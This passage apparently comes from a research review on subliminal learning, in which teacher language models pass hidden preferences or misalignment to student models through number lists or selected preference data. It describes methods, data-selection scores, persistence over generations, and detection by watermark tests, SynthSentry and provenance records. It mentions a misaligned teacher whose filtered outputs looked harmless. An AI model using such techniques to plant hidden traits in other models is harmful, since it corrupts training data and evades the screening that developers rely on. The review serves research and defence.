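Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the numbers still had some meaning that the earlier researchers overlooked. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the parameters of the model from which they made both teacher and student. Noise should blur real associations, and so weaken the effect if it depends on them. Instead, the shift in preferences became 1.9 times as large in one model and 1.3 times as large in another. This suggests that the signal relies heavily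 on accidental connections, like the one between owls and 7 in the tiny model.

### The dispute about low-rank training

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is a by-product of a cheap training method. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original table of weights W unchanged and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

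B has only r columns and A only r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full training adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of r = 8 adjusts 64,000.

In their experiments, transfer rose and then fell as the rank increased. It peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and disappeared under full training. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes each conversation. The table shows how often rank-32 students of a teacher that favored wolves named the wolf. The underlying model was Alibaba's Qwen, and the prompts identified it as either Qwen or ChatGPT.

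| Prompt during training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Qwen" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| "ChatGPT" | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| None | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

In every column, either the result under the matching prompt stands out or the training makes little difference. A developer who tested the second student only with the Qwen prompt would conclude that it had no preference for wolves.

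Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also saw the effect only under low-rank training, but they treat this as part of the mechanism. A language model turns text into many internal numbers, called activations. The instruction to love cats shifts these in roughly the same direction each time, and the student learns a similar shift. When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher while it wrote its lists, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Preferences for animals whose shift couldn't change the model's stated favourite, such as frogs and raccoons, didn't pass to the student either.

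This account may not apply to every model. Hadley and Gultepe found no matching shift in students whose teachers had received an instruction, even though those students clearly acquired the preference.

The newest experiments count against the idea that subliminal learning is a LoRA artefact. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at every rank. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the rate separately for each rank, and transfer no longer rose and then fell with rank. The lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. But with 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly.

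Repeating a small dataset didn't have the same effect. At the higher ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 lists produced less transfer than two passes over 25,800. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small dataset, but the simplest way to fit a very large one is to become like the teacher. They also found that penalties for moving far from the original model strengthened the transfer, though developers might expect them to limit it.

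The absence of a trait in one training run is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe. The same lists might have an effect at a different rank, or if the developer adds more of them.

### Transfer between different models

Using a teacher from a different model family weakens the effect in number lists, but doesn't always remove it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) studied two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They checked whether each student was more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal.

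| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared start isn't strictly necessary, then, but without it most transfer is absent or very small.

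Ordinary language crosses between models more easily. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that a model can pass on a trait by choosing data instead of writing it. Their method starts with an existing collection of questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and gives each pair the score

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)].

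Here p is the question, r⁺ the preferred answer, r⁻ the rejected one, s an instruction such as "You really love owls", and π the teacher's probability. Suppose the teacher gives the preferred answer twice the probability of the rejected one without the instruction, and three times the probability of the rejected one with it. The score is then log 3 − log 2 ≈ 0.41. The method keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains a student to favour the preferred answers. Each pair fits the instruction only slightly better than average, but training on thousands of them shifts the student in the same direction.

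*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that data chosen in this way, unlike the number lists, affects different student models. Feng and colleagues reproduced the basic effect with answers from Stack Exchange, a website where people answer each other's questions. A model's preferences can therefore enter a dataset even if people wrote all of it.

Lecture notes from MIT suggest that such data amplifies tendencies a model already has instead of teaching it anything new. Different models learn from much of the same human writing, so they may well share many of those tendencies.

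Some signals that seem hidden are only faint. In a related experiment, Draganov and colleagues had biased teacher models answer everyday requests, then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the bias. The bias still passed between model families. But Feng and colleagues later reported that the text contained subtle traces of the bias, which people and models could often identify.

Skills can also pass through unrelated text. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model learned to count the letters in words and then answered general requests. A student trained on those answers got better at counting letters, while a student of an ordinary teacher still scored 26.6%, as it had before training. The teacher and student were copies of the same model, so this doesn't show that skills can pass between unrelated models.

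### Ten generations of students

Repeated training on model output can destroy variety, so a hidden trait might also fade. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations. They trained three copies of a Qwen model on 90 short examples that named the owl, then had each copy write lists of numbers. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on each set of lists, which did not contain the word "owl", and had it write new lists for the next generation.

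The researchers asked each model 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each. The first teachers always mentioned owls. Their students mentioned them in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model mentioned them in none of its 300 answers. Most of the drop came between the first teachers and their students, when the training data changed from sentences about owls to numbers.

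Vo and colleagues also measured how far each student's activations had shifted from the original model's in the same direction as the owl-loving teachers'. In the tenth generation, this shift was still about 57% as large as the teachers'.

When the researchers removed Qwen's usual system prompt, the tenth-generation students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but the internal measure stayed positive on all 20 questions in every lineage. A positive reading alone is weak evidence, because a decoy direction unrelated to owls also gave positive readings. The researchers got stronger evidence by adding the students' own shift in activations to the original model, which then mentioned owls in up to 18.9% of its answers, even without the system prompt.

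These three lineages aren't a fair sample. The researchers chose two of them because an unusually large share of the teacher's output passed the filter. Among eight teachers trained in the same way with different random seeds, that share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In another lineage, where very little passed, the trait died out. But the third lineage, which the researchers had picked in advance, ended at 20%, close to the other two.

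Each generation also restarted from the original model. This experiment does not show what would happen if each student continued from its predecessor's parameters, or if the lists made up only a small part of a large and varied dataset.

### Watermarks that survive training

A company can mark its model's output so that it can recognise the text later. One common method uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, with a new division at each position. The model slightly favours green words. Readers don't notice this, but someone with the key can identify the text by counting the green words.

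A student model trained on such text may pick up a weak version of the habit. Vo and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Sander and colleagues in which a standard watermark detector missed this trace, but a test designed to find it could do so with high statistical confidence.

To see why a special test can work, suppose half of the words in unmarked text are green. If G of n words are green, the usual test score is

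z = (G − n/2)/(√n/2).

A student that writes green words 51% of the time would typically get these scores:

| Words checked | Score z | Chance that unmarked text scores at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 100,000 | 6.3 | About 1 in 8 billion |

The calculation treats the words as independent, so a real test must allow for repeated phrases. The test can also miss real cases, as well as raise false alarms. If the investigator requires a score of at least 2, a test on 10,000 words will miss a student like this one about half the time.

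Such a test could show that a student model probably learned from a company's watermarked text. It wouldn't show whether the teacher model had a bias toward owls, and it can't detect training data from models without a watermark.

### Screening an unlabelled collection

Most developers who collect text from the web don't have anyone's watermark key. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate from the text alone whether a collection contains model output. Their program measures how varied the vocabulary is, how often rare phrases appear, and how much three small language models differ in their predictability scores for each document. Model-written text tends to have a less varied vocabulary, fewer rare phrases and smaller differences between the scores.

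The program compares these measurements, f, with those of text from before generative models were common:

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

Here μ is the average in the older text, and Σ describes how much the measurements vary and how they are correlated. If the measurements were uncorrelated, a collection 3 standard deviations from the average on one, 4 on another and 0 on the third would score 5.

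The researchers set thresholds meant to wrongly flag 5% or 1% of clean collections. These rates are hard to keep to with legal documents, medical notes and computer code, because people also write these repetitively. A simple method of choosing the threshold produced about four times as many false alarms as intended, while a more careful method came close to the target.

The experiments were small, covered only English text, and used fairly weak models to generate the synthetic text. Myakala and colleagues also assume that nobody is trying to deceive the program. They found no loss of accuracy from training on the contaminated text at this scale, so they couldn't show that removing it helps.

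Even a perfect detector of synthetic text wouldn't solve the problem of hidden traits. It would label lists as synthetic whether they came from the owl-loving model or an ordinary one, and Stack Exchange answers as human whichever model had selected them.

Other methods look for the trait itself. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* presents SALVE, which searches for an instruction that would explain a dataset. Given pairs selected for a hidden trait, it recovered instructions that reflected the trait. Hadley and Gultepe found another possible signal in the parameter changes that a dataset would cause. They found it only for teachers whose activations they had shifted directly, not for the more usual kind of teacher, which is instructed to love owls.

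### What a provenance record adds

A useful provenance record for the owl lists would give the exact version of the model that wrote them, its system prompt, the filter, and the number of lists the filter rejected. Reading all 10,000 lists would reveal none of this. The record would also let developers check whether their student is built from the same model, which would make it especially likely to pick up that model's traits.

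The rejected material can be informative too. When Cloud and colleagues filtered the mathematics solutions, they threw out 56% of those from the misaligned teacher, compared with 12% and 23% for the two control teachers. All three filtered datasets contained only correct and apparently harmless solutions. Someone with a record of the rejections would have had reason to look more closely at the misaligned teacher.

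A record of only a model's latest teacher can omit the source of a trait. In Vo and colleagues' experiment, the tenth student learned from lists written by a model that had also trained only on lists. The sentences about owls had entered the chain nine models earlier. Outsiders often can't trace a model's ancestry even one step back. Cloud and colleagues learned from an interview with an OpenAI developer that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o shared a starting point.

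Adding the results of behavioural tests helps only partly. Tang and colleagues trained teacher models on documents that described bears as people's favourite animal. When they moved those statements from the end of each document to the beginning, the teachers showed about the same preference for bears but passed much less of it to their students.

Testing the student only for the teacher's exact trait can also miss the effect. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that when a teacher's favourite colour was emerald, its student's probability of answering "green" rose by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 comparisons with colours, animals and other preferences, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own.

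To use a complete record, a developer also has to know which entries matter. The record would show that a teacher model had trained on insecure code, but before researchers discovered the wider effects of such training, a developer might have thought it affected only programming.
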